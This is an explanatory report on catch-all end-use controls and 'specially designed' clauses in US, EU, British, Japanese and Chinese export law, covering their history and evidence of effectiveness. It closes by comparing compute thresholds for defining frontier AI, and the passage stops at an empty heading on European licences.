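# Catch-all end-use controls and "specially designed" clauses in export law, and their use for defining frontier AI

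## Why do control lists need a backstop?

Export controls restrict the goods, software and technology that leave a state's territory. An exporter must get a licence, which is written permission from the government, before shipping certain products to certain places. Most products that need a licence appear on a control list, an official catalogue of weapons and of items with both civilian and military uses, called dual-use items. *Export Control*, by Héau, Maletta and Brockmann, gives the example of triethanolamine, a chemical widely used in soap and cosmetics that is also a precursor of mustard gas.

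Control lists cover only a small part of trade. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a US Commerce Department official, put the share of American exports outside the department's list at over 95 per cent. Much of the sorting depends on parameters, which are measurable properties, such as speed, range or purity, that determine whether an item falls under an entry. The UK Government's *Export of Goods (Control) Order 1992*, for instance, covers hydrazine, a rocket fuel, at concentrations of 70 per cent or more, and explosives with a detonation velocity above 8,700 metres per second. An exporter, a customs officer and a judge can all use the same laboratory result to check whether an item falls under such an entry, without knowing anything about the buyer.

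Most entries on control lists come from five groups of supplier states. The Zangger Committee lists nuclear materials and equipment whose export triggers international safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1974, keeps a similar list and another of nuclear-related dual-use items. The Australia Group (1985) covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and other means of delivery. The Wassenaar Arrangement, created in 1995, covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods. It succeeded CoCom, the committee through which Western states had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. The agreed lists take legal effect only when member governments write them into their own rules. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) observes that some lists go many years between changes.

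### How a buyer gets round a list

Suppose a missile programme wants hydrazine and its purchasing agent orders a 69 per cent solution. That concentration is too low for the British entry to apply, though the customer and the rocket are the same and the chemical is nearly the same. The agent could choose a concentration below the threshold because governments publish the lists.

Real buyers had also long been splitting their orders into items too minor to appear on the international lists, according to a German government report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1992). In December 1990, Germany extended its licence requirement to partial blueprints, because a sender could pass on a design in pieces and the recipient could draw the missing part on the spot (Bundesregierung, *Aufhebbare Zwölfte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung*, 1990).

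Courts can close some gaps in a control list by reading its entries broadly. *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (Rietz 2002), a defence lawyer's account, describes an exporter who shipped small straight tubes to the Khan Research Laboratories, a uranium enrichment plant in Pakistan. Once bent, the tubes would serve as "scoops", the parts that draw enriched uranium gas out of a centrifuge. The defence argued that unbent tubes were not yet the listed item. The Stuttgart court disagreed in 1998, because anyone could bend them by hand, and sent the exporter to prison. But courts can only read an entry broadly if it exists, so this approach doesn't cover an ordinary pump or furnace that nobody thought to list, or that governments have taken off the list.

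Lowering the parameters and lengthening the lists would still let buyers choose items just below the new thresholds, and it would create more licensing work. Nilsson reports that the United States processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, after the large decontrols at the end of the Cold War. Tighter lists would have brought back much of that paperwork, mostly for harmless trade. Nilsson presents the catch-all control, a rule that requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its suspected end use or end user, as the way to keep the decontrols and still stop dangerous sales.

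### Iraq and the spread of catch-all controls

The case of Iraq made this a political matter. According to Nilsson, American officials discovered before and during the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The Wisconsin Project, a research group affiliated with the University of Wisconsin Law School, reviewed the records of 771 licences that the Commerce Department had approved for Iraq between 1985 and 1990, for dual-use goods worth $1.5 billion. US intelligence officials knew that some of the buyers were working on nuclear weapons and missiles.

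Those 771 sales are weaker evidence for a backstop than they may seem, because exporters had applied for licences and officials had granted them, in some cases without consulting the Defense, State or Energy Departments as federal rules required. Controlling more items would not have fixed that licensing failure. A better example is an order for four furnaces, which Iraq said it needed to make artificial limbs for war victims. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* recounts that the four together would have formed a production line for atomic bomb and missile parts, far more than the stated purpose required. CoCom had dropped its controls on thirty categories of equipment on 1 July 1990, and the White House had to step in when the furnaces were already crated for shipment.

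The United States had had a catch-all control for nuclear end uses since the early 1980s. On 13 December 1990 the White House (1990) announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), which would extend the catch-all to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. It also included worldwide controls on 50 chemicals and penalties for US citizens who knowingly took part in missile or chemical weapons projects. A White House statement of 7 March 1991 linked the resulting regulations to Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons and Scud missiles, and described the controls as if they were all already in force.

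*Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (Bush, 1991) reports that officials published three regulations on 13 March. Two took effect at once. One raised the number of controlled chemical precursors from 11 to 50, and the other required licences for certain weapons-related equipment bound for 28 destinations. The third, the catch-all, was still a proposal out for public comment on 21 June. It would require a licence for any export if the exporter knew, or the government had informed them, that it was destined for a chemical, biological or missile programme. The Commerce Department put the rule into effect later that year.

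Britain introduced its "end-use" control in December 1990, the same month as the EPCI announcement, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1992), the parliamentary record. The control made it an offence to export goods without a licence if the exporter knew or suspected that they were for chemical or biological weapons. An earlier answer, in Hansard (1991), dates the accompanying order on chemical precursors to 20 December and confirms that the control covered any chemical, listed or not. In May 1991 the government decided to extend the control to nuclear weapons and missiles (a further answer in Hansard, 1991).

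German reform began earlier and had a second cause. In 1984, according to a White House report of September 1991, West Germany introduced licences for whole chemical plants and certain chemical equipment, chiefly to stop the firm Karl Kolb from supplying Iraq's chemical weapons site at Samarra. The firm challenged the blocking of its shipments in court and won. The broader overhaul started in 1989, the year Libya's purchases for a chemical weapons plant at Rabta came to light. In December 1990 the government drew up a list of especially sensitive countries, including Iraq, partly to warn exporters. By March 1992 it had a general clause, which it called a "catch-all" in English, covering all goods that an exporter knew were for weapons production in the receiving country. The government said it needed the clause because orders were being split and because the international lists still had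 gaps. There was no agreed model list, for example, of equipment that could make chemical weapons.

The European Union followed on 19 December 1994, when its Council adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994). According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 1994/3381* (1994), it entered into force at the end of that month and applied from 1 July 1995. The usual account, in which the Gulf War produced the catch-all, is therefore only partly right. The American nuclear rule was about a decade old by then, Germany was responding to Libya as well as Iraq, and Britain introduced its first control before the fighting started. Because of Iraq, a control on nuclear exports became a general one and spread among the main Western suppliers within about four years.

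### Three kinds of backstop

The catch-all is one of three devices that back up the numerical thresholds. Part II of the British order of 1992, for example, has no thresholds. It prohibits the unlicensed export of any materials, equipment or software capable of use in making nuclear weapons, or missiles to carry them, if the exporter knows that this is the likely use. An exporter who merely has grounds for suspicion must make all reasonable enquiries and satisfy himself that the suspicion is wrong. The agent with the 69 per cent hydrazine therefore gains nothing if the seller knows about the rocket. A seller who knows nothing may still ship, and what counts as knowing is hard to settle.

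A design clause controls an item because someone designed it for a listed purpose or a listed product. The same British order covers rifles "and specially designed components therefor". A numerical threshold could not single out those components, since a rifle contains dozens of small parts and any measurement that covered its springs would also cover springs in other machines. The clause separates them by origin, so a spring developed for the rifle needs a licence and a stock spring from a catalogue does not, at least on the ordinary reading of the words. Exporters have to interpret the phrase themselves, because the definitions at the head of the order's military list explain "laser" and "robot" but not "specially designed". The list's definition of a vehicle "modified for military use" relies on the same undefined phrase, since it depends on whether the vehicle has received a "specially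 designed military component".

The last device is a notice to a specific firm. When the first catch-all controls arrived, American exporters complained that they did not know which customers worried the government. Officials responded with what Nilsson calls the "informed" process, in which several agencies review a proposed sale and then tell the exporter that it carries an unacceptable risk. For example, an exporter might write to the Commerce Department about an unfamiliar buyer and receive such a warning in reply. The exporter then counts as informed and cannot claim ignorance. The department can also notify every exporter at once by publishing a troubling customer's name in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rule changes.

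Under Article 4 of the 1994 European regulation, a firm needed an authorisation to export unlisted goods once its authorities had informed it of a possible weapons use. If the firm found out for itself, it only had to tell the authorities, who then decided whether to require an authorisation.

The three devices differ in who must judge whether the control applies. A design clause depends on what the maker intended, which engineering records may show. A catch-all depends on the recipient's plans and how much the exporter knew about them. With a notice, officials decide, which gives the firm certainty but limits the control to cases they have spotted.

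### The same gap in definitions of AI

Export controls based on what an item is designed for already cover some AI software. Héau and colleagues give the example of AI software specially designed for use with a controlled military or dual-use item. But a general-purpose model isn't designed for use with a particular controlled item. Lawmakers and researchers have mostly gone back to numerical thresholds to define the most capable of these models, usually called frontier AI.

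The number is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Common thresholds are 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. A developer can send the weights abroad over a network, and Héau and colleagues point out that physical border checks cannot stop such transfers.

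A compute threshold has the same strengths as the hydrazine entry. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector with access to the records can check the figure afterwards. The threshold also has the same weakness, because a developer can escape it, for example by planning a run to finish just below it.

How much that matters depends on what the definition is used for. If a company that meets it only has to file a report, a few escapes are tolerable. They would be far more serious under the Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, but developers could still build narrow AI systems. A single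 outside project developing advanced AI could defeat the purpose of the arrangement, and every outside developer would have a reason to describe its work as narrow.

Export law is an imperfect model for such a boundary, since it mostly governs things that cross a border and the moratorium would govern work done at home. But the controls of the early 1990s did cover some activities directly. EPCI penalised Americans who knowingly helped foreign weapons projects, and Germany controlled its specialists' work on such projects abroad, on the view that exporting "heads" was as dangerous as exporting goods. Both rules depended on the work's purpose, which is easier to recognise in a weapons project than in a forbidden AI project, because the code, chips and staff that train a permitted model can also train a prohibited one.

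## What makes a catch-all control apply?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs US dual-use export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under its *General Prohibitions*, a person may export without a licence unless the regulations specifically require one. Most ordinary products are not on the BIS control list and can go to most countries without a licence, but the catch-all controls in Part 744 of the EAR can still apply to them.

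According to *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, a catch-all applies if the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited end use or end user, or if BIS has informed the exporter of one. The rules also apply abroad, because items "subject to the EAR" include American-made goods already outside the United States, foreign products with enough controlled American content, and some foreign products made directly with American technology, software or equipment. A distributor in Germany who resells an American valve to Pakistan therefore has to check Part 744 too.

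### Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons

Under the nuclear rule, § 744.2, an exporter needs a licence for an item they know will be used, "directly or indirectly", in certain nuclear activities. The rule applies to every item subject to the EAR and to every destination except 22 countries, most of them NATO members. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), which reproduces Part 744 as of March 2024, lists the activities. They are any work on nuclear explosives, and work on reactors, fuel plants or storage sites that are not under safeguards (inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency). The rule also covers reprocessing spent fuel, making heavy water, separating isotopes and making plutonium fuel, even under safeguards, because this work could produce material for a bomb. Tongele and colleagues note that uranium mining, fusion research and most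 trade with safeguarded facilities generally fall outside the rule.

The missile rule, § 744.3, also covers all items. It applies worldwide to rockets and drones of any range that are meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, except for the British and French nuclear forces. In 22 listed countries, among them China, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, it applies to any rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, including space launchers and reconnaissance drones. In those countries it also covers rockets and drones whose range or purpose the exporter cannot determine. A seller who knows that its bolts are going into a drone in Jordan, but cannot find out how far the drone flies, therefore needs a licence. Under most of Part 744, by contrast, not knowing helps the exporter.

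Section 744.4, the rule on chemical and biological weapons, requires a licence for sales to a weapons programme in any country, whether an ally or North Korea. It also covers complete plants for making listed chemical weapons precursors, except in Australia Group countries. BIS reviews missile, chemical and biological applications case by case and refuses any export that would make a "material contribution" to the weapons.

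### Work by US persons

An American can help a weapons project without exporting anything American, so Section 744.6 controls what "US persons" do. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, anyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. US persons need a licence to "support" nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, with country limits much like those in the rules on items. They also need one to support plants for chemical weapons precursors or certain foreign military intelligence services.

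The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the government's online text as of August 2026, defines support broadly. It includes shipping foreign goods from one foreign country to another, arranging such a shipment, and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the end use. An American broker in Dubai can break this rule by finding a buyer for a French machine tool, even if no part of the machine ever came under US jurisdiction, and an American engineer can break it by taking a job on a foreign missile project. The "may assist" standard is also easier to meet than the one for items, which requires the exporter to know that the item *will* serve the weapons work.

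### Military and military-intelligence end uses

The rules so far concern weapons that nearly every government agrees should not spread. Section 744.21 concerns ordinary armed forces, and the items it covers depend on the country. For Belarus and Russia, it covers all items subject to the EAR. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only the items in a supplement to Part 744, such as certain machine tools, lasers, cameras, telecommunications equipment and aircraft parts. The supplement draws mostly on the least restricted entries of the control list, so many of these items could go to a civilian buyer in China without a licence.

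The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines military end uses and end users broadly. Its *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines a military end use as anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair, development or production of military items. A military end user may be an army, a national police force or any firm whose work is intended to support military end uses. For example, a civilian company in Shanghai that overhauls engines for army trucks would qualify. BIS's Military End-User List had 57 entries, all in China, when Tongele and colleagues prepared their slides. The list is not exhaustive, so an exporter must still work out whether an unlisted Chinese customer meets the definition.

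Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence services and covers all items, even for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names agencies such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The bureau reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, meaning it will refuse them unless the applicant shows a good reason not to.

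| Rule | Items | End use or end user | Where it applies | What the exporter must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 744.2 | All subject to the EAR | Nuclear explosives, unsafeguarded nuclear work, sensitive fuel-cycle work | All but 22 countries | The item will serve the activity, directly or indirectly |
| § 744.3 | All subject to the EAR | Rockets and drones | Worldwide if for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; otherwise 22 countries | The item will go into such a project, or into one of unknown range or purpose in the 22 countries |
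| § 744.4 | All subject to the EAR | Chemical and biological weapons; precursor plants | Worldwide; plants only outside the Australia Group | The item will serve the activity |
| § 744.6 | None needed | "Support" by US persons for the weapons above or for military intelligence | Depends on the end use | The work may assist the end use |
| § 744.21 | All for Belarus and Russia; a short list for the rest | Military end uses and end users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela | The item is intended, at least in part, for them |
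| § 744.22 | All subject to the EAR | Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela | The item is intended, at least in part, for it |

Every rule in the table also applies once BIS has informed the exporter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to widen these controls. In December 2022 Congress allowed it to regulate American help to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using that authority to regulate help to military end users, military production and intelligence agencies. According to Tongele and colleagues, BIS received about 70 comments on this and a companion proposal. Several commenters wanted the limits on US persons to cover only help to organisations that the government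 had named. The text of § 744.6 in force in August 2026 did not include the proposed additions.

### What counts as knowledge

The EAR definition of knowledge, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, because a catch-all that required certainty about the end use would cover very few exporters. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of facts or conscious disregard of known ones. The law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement describes high probability as "an equal alternative to actual knowledge" and advises manufacturers to expect regulators to rely on it.

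The definition gives no figure for how high the probability must be. In October 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. Under those changes, a 51 per cent chance would have been enough, and an exporter could no longer have defended itself by showing that it was unusually trusting. The old wording was still in force in August 2026. On an ordinary reading of it, a seller who sees a one-in-five chance that a furnace is for missiles does not "know" that it is, however bad the result would be if it were.

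In practice, firms rely more on *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance that suggests an improper end use, end user or destination. The bureau's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who declines routine installation, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and equipment built for 120 volts being shipped to a country that uses 220.

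If a firm sees no red flags, it may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate. If it sees one, it must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. It may ship if the answers explain the red flag, but if they don't and it ships anyway, it risks a finding that it had knowledge. BIS tells exporters who still have concerns to drop the sale or to submit the facts, usually as a licence application, and wait.

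The guidance also forbids companies from "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding bad news, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. Self-blinding doesn't protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor when penalising a violation. Managers also can't rely on their own ignorance, because the law may attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm.

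These rules work better against careless sellers than against careful buyers, because a firm has to ask questions only when information it receives in the normal course of business raises a red flag. A procurement agent who supplies a plausible factory, a sensible quantity and a normal shipping route raises none, so an honest seller has nothing to follow up. The red flags are also guidance, which by its own terms does not change or interpret the EAR. BIS can therefore use an unexplained red flag as evidence that the seller knew, but it still has to prove its case.

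In September 2025 BIS added an entry that requires exporters to research a customer's ownership. It applies when an exporter knows that a foreign customer has an owner on the Entity List, the public list of foreign parties that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. The exporter must then find out how large the owner's share is or, failing that, obtain a licence if the rules on that owner would require one. Two months later BIS suspended the entry until 9 November 2026.

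### "Is informed" letters and public notices

Each of the rules above also has a clause that lets BIS inform a person that a specific export, or any export of specified items to a certain end user, needs a licence. BIS may do this when there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item for the prohibited purpose or divert it to that purpose. Unlike the knowledge test, this test lets officials consider how much harm the use would cause as well as how likely it is, so a small chance of a very dangerous use may be enough. The clauses do not require BIS to show the exporter its evidence.

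An individual notice is usually an "is informed" letter. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue or direct one, and under most of the sections a spoken notice must be followed by a written one within two working days. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter has to stop the shipment and apply for a license. Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that each letter sets its own scope and licensing policy, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter on the AI developer Anthropic.

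BIS also sends letters that have less legal force. According to its guidance, in March 2024 it began sending companies "supplier lists" of foreign parties that had diverted sensitive goods to Russia, so that the companies could look for red flags. According to *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, BIS uses these milder letters to ask a firm to check a customer more closely or voluntarily stop dealing with it, whereas a firm that ignores an "is informed" letter violates the EAR and faces administrative or criminal penalties. Venable adds that a firm that receives a "red flag" letter and ships without a proper inquiry can expect a heavier penalty in any later administrative case.

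The Entity List and the Military End-User List are public notices that inform every exporter at once. A passage in § 744.6 also publicly informs all US persons that they need a licence for certain work connected with advanced chip factories in China and other listed countries.

BIS can also extend a rule by notice. For China, the knowledge trigger in § 744.21 covers only a short list of items, but BIS can use a notice to require a licence for any item. The absence of a notice does not excuse an exporter who has knowledge. A letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor can keep selling the same product to the same buyer until it gets its own letter or learns what the buyer is doing. A public notice avoids that unfairness, but it also alerts the buyer that the government is watching.

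### Article 4 of the EU regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) contains the European Union's current catch-all. Article 4 covers unlisted dual-use items that are or may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles that can deliver them. It also covers items for military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods already exported illegally from the EU.

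As under the 1994 regulation, an exporter needs an authorisation if the authorities have *informed* it of a possible listed use, and must notify them if it is *aware* of one. If the exporter only has *grounds for suspecting* a listed use, EU law imposes no duty, but Article 4(3) allows each member state to require an authorisation under national law.

According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 16 of the 27 member states had adopted that option by May 2026, including Italy, Sweden, Austria and Ireland. The count includes Belgium, where the option applies in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland had not adopted it, so suspicion alone does not trigger the control in several of the Union's largest exporting countries.

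Article 5 of the same regulation has another catch-all, for unlisted cyber-surveillance products that could be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Ten member states, again counting Belgium in part, have extended it to exporters who have only grounds to suspect such a use. Catch-all controls evidently work for end uses other than weapons, provided that the law can describe them.

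Article 4 leaves more of the decision to officials than the American rules do. An American exporter who knows that a furnace is for a missile plant needs a licence at once, while a European exporter who knows this must report it to the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. But the regulation does not define "aware", and it has no counterpart to the American clause on high probability. So in a country that has not adopted the suspicion test, an exporter with strong but incomplete evidence has a better argument for not reporting it.

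### A pump with a vague end use

Suppose a trading company in Dubai orders ten small water pumps. Its end-use statement reads "general industrial purposes" and names no final customer. The pumps are not on any control list, and neither the company nor its address appears on a government list of restricted parties.

An American manufacturer exporting to the United Arab Emirates first checks whether the product or the destination requires a licence. Neither does, so it turns to Part 744. The missile rule could apply because the UAE is one of its 22 countries, the nuclear rule because the UAE is not exempt, and the chemical and biological weapons rule because it is worldwide. But the manufacturer does not know of any missile, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons use for its product.

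Buying through a trading company is normal, but reluctance to describe the end use is the first red flag on the bureau's list, so the manufacturer has to ask. If the trader names a municipal waterworks and sends a contract and a delivery address that check out, the sale can go ahead.

Suppose instead that the trader replies that its client is confidential. This may be innocent, since traders often hide their customers so that the manufacturer cannot sell to them directly. But the red flag remains, and under the guidance the manufacturer should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS. If it ships, and the pumps turn up in the cooling system of a Pakistani enrichment plant, BIS can argue that it wilfully avoided the facts. The manufacturer would answer that a vague statement does not make uranium enrichment highly probable, and that might well be a good answer. It would fail if an email had mentioned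 a "centrifuge hall", because the manufacturer would then have knowledge and would need a licence under § 744.2. The manufacturer would also need a licence, whatever it knew, if BIS had sent it an "is informed" letter about the trader.

If the real customer is a Chinese arms factory, the military rule depends on the size of the pumps as well as their end use. For China, the rule applies only to certain control list entries, including 2B999, which covers industrial pumps for motors of 5 horsepower or more. The manufacturer could knowingly sell smaller pumps to the factory, unless BIS had issued a notice or the factory was subject to some other restriction.

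If the manufacturer were in Stuttgart and had only the vague statement to go on, Article 4 would allow it to ship, because the German authorities have sent no notice and the firm isn't aware of a listed use. If it received the email about the centrifuge hall, it would have to notify the authorities, who would decide whether the export needed authorisation.

If the firm were in Graz, Austria, it would also have to consider whether it had grounds for suspicion. Suspicion counts only if it concerns one of the uses in Article 4, and a vague statement is some evidence that the buyer is concealing something, but not of what. An Austrian firm could reasonably conclude that it needs no authorisation. A cautious one would ask first, and it has more legal reason to do so than the German firm.

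### Britain, Japan and China

Britain kept the EU's older regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), when it left the Union. Under the British version, an exporter needs an authorisation once the Secretary of State has informed it that unlisted items may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell the government, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. British law also applies to an exporter that only suspects such a use, on the same terms as the 1992 order.

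Britain also controls exports for military end uses in countries under an arms embargo. In 2022 the government widened this control to cover items for use by those countries' armed forces, police or security services, and added China to the destinations. The wider control applies only when the government has informed the exporter, so firms do not have to judge every sale to a foreign police force.

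Japan's catch-all covers nearly all goods except food and timber, and Japanese law divides its triggers into "objective" and "inform" requirements. The objective requirements depend on what the exporter can learn from the contract, the customer or similar sources. One is met if the goods will be used to help develop or make weapons of mass destruction. Another is met if the customer does such work, has done it before, or appears on the government's Foreign End User List. The inform requirement is met when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry notifies the exporter. Trusted destinations (Group A) were exempt from the catch-all.

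For conventional weapons, the Japanese rules were much lighter until October 2025. Except for shipments to countries under a UN arms embargo, an exporter needed a licence only if the ministry had sent a notice. Since 9 October 2025, exporters of certain higher-risk unlisted goods must check the use and the user when they ship outside Group A. The ministry can now also send notices about shipments to Group A countries, in case a buyer there passes the goods on. Because the duty to check is limited to certain product categories, exporters do not have to investigate every sale of an ordinary product.

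Article 12 of China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires an exporter to apply for a licence for unlisted goods, technologies or services if it knows or should know of any of three risks, or if the authorities have notified it of one. The first two are use in weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery, and use for terrorism. The third is danger to "national security and interests", which is not tied to any weapon, activity or type of customer. An exporter can ask the authorities whether an item is controlled, but it can hardly judge for itself what might endanger the national interest, so in practice how this part of the clause applies depends heavily on officials.

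| Country | Officials inform the exporter | The exporter knows | The exporter only suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence needed | Licence needed; awareness of a high probability is enough | Must ask questions; may ship if the answers explain the red flag |
| European Union | Licence needed | Must notify; authorities decide | Licence needed in 16 member states (Belgium in part) |
| Britain | Licence needed | Must notify; government decides | Licence needed for weapons of mass destruction, unless enquiries remove the suspicion |
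| Japan | Licence needed | Licence needed if the use or user meets the objective requirements | No general duty, but a customer's past work or listing can be enough |
| China | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed if the exporter should have known |

### International commitments

The supplier groups behind the control lists adopted catch-alls about a decade after the leading exporters. The Australia Group added one to its guidelines in 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Members of each group agree to require authorisation for unlisted items that may be intended for the weapons that group covers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's narrower 2003 statement covers unlisted dual-use items for military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and only when the authorities have informed the exporter. All four are political commitments,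 and each government decides how to put them into law, so national rules can differ as much as Germany's and Austria's do.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is binding on every state. It requires "appropriate effective" controls on exports of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as end-user controls, but it does not mention catch-alls. Its definition of "related materials" covers items in multilateral treaties and arrangements or on national control lists, so a state that controlled only listed items could argue that it had complied. Other governments may still count weak controls against that state. When BIS reviews an application under the nuclear catch-all, it considers, among other factors, whether the recipient state has export controls of the kind the resolution describes that are good enough to stop the item from being diverted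 to a weapons programme.

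## How well do catch-all controls work?

An exporter that turns down a suspicious order usually leaves no public record, so nobody can count the dangerous sales that catch-all controls have prevented. The evidence consists of seized shipments, parts recovered from weapons, licensing statistics and a small number of prosecutions. A catch-all can succeed even if the buyer eventually finds another supplier, because it can still delay an illicit programme and add to its costs, which Evans lists among the reasons for having export controls.

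### Goods seized on the way to Iran

The most detailed public evidence comes from the UN Panel of Experts that monitored the Security Council's sanctions on Iran. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014) covers 30 cases from about a year's work. Most reportedly concerned Iran's nuclear programme and a few its ballistic missiles. Only three of the items were on the sanctions' control lists. The rest fell below the lists' thresholds, and governments stopped them under catch-all provisions.

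One shipment contained several hundred inverters, which change the frequency of the current that drives a motor. They ran at up to 400 hertz, too low for the sanctions lists, so an official relying only on the lists would have had to let them through. The centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant needed about 1,000 hertz. Several industry and government experts told the panel that upgrading some of the inverters would not be difficult, but the manufacturer said it was impossible.

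Valves show how much a control list can leave out. The nuclear dual-use list covers a valve only if it is at least 5 millimetres in size, has a bellows seal, and is made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. Experts told the panel that such valves are a fairly small fraction of those an industrial-scale nuclear plant needs. Some of the unlisted valves resemble petrochemical valves, which Iran buys in quantity for legitimate reasons. Iran also used a petrochemical company as cover to buy valves for its heavy water reactor at Arak.

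The figure of 27 unlisted items out of 30 is not a reliable measure of what Iran was buying, because the panel worked mainly from incidents that governments chose to report. The sample leaves out shipments that got through and orders that a manufacturer or licensing office quietly refused. Governments may also report some kinds of seizure more readily than others. The cases do show that Iran's suppliers handled many useful goods that no list covered, and that governments could sometimes stop these goods anyway.

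The 30 cases are weaker evidence that governments stopped the right goods. In all of them the authorities acted on intelligence that the items were for prohibited work, but in most the panel could not find out more about any link to such work or to a sanctioned organisation. Eight cases had no shipping documents. According to the panel, Iran also hid lawful trade in the same ways, so a hidden customer did not prove a weapons purpose, and some of the seized goods may have been for ordinary factories.

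With one exception, the authorities intercepted the shipments in third countries, too late for a manufacturer to ask questions or a licensing office to refuse the export. In these cases the catch-all gave officials along the route a legal reason to seize the cargo, but it had not made the original seller apply for a licence. In three cases the documents named a freight forwarder as the recipient, which is one of the red flags in the American guidance.

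Sellers' governments missed some listed goods too. In December 2012 a state seized 7,200 kilograms of carbon fibre from a ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The papers named a private individual in Mashhad as the recipient. Toray, the Japanese manufacturer, tested a sample and confirmed that the fibre was above the control threshold. Listing an item makes a violation easier to prove, but it doesn't stop someone who is willing to ignore the licence requirement.

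An earlier report by the UN Panel of Experts (2011) found that sanctions were slowing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and had forced Iran to change how it bought goods below the thresholds. That finding covers sanctions as a whole, including financial measures and port inspections, so it is hard to say how much the catch-alls contributed. By 2014 the panel thought authorities were finding it increasingly hard to connect unlisted goods to a prohibited user, possibly because Iran had become better at hiding the connection.

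Governments then reported fewer cases. The Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* summarises a later report in which buyers were still falsifying end uses and seeking goods just below the thresholds. The drop in reports could reflect fewer purchases, better concealment or governments' reluctance to disturb the nuclear negotiations.

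### Foreign parts in North Korean and Russian weapons

Recovered weapons contain the parts that got through, which seizures miss. After North Korea launched its Unha-3 rocket in December 2012, the South Korean navy recovered debris from the sea. A UN panel traced foreign components in the debris to manufacturers in several countries, and many of the components were ordinary commercial products.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine produced a much larger sample. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component. It identified about 80 of them as subject to US export controls. Iranian drones that Russia fired at Ukraine also contained many Western commercial parts.

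Such finds prove that a programme obtained a part, but they rarely show what the sellers knew at the time. A chip may have been bought years earlier for a civilian product and passed through several distributors before it reached an arms factory. If none of the sellers knew its destination, the knowledge trigger was not met. Mass-market electronics are therefore the hardest case for a catch-all, since a manufacturer may sell millions of identical chips and never learn who most of the final customers are.

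Governments responded partly by adding the unlisted parts to control lists. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the EU expanded its restrictions on technology exports to Russia during 2024 in light of information from the battlefield. But a government can add a part only after learning that it matters, and in this case governments learned that by taking parts out of weapons.

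### Licences and refusals in Europe

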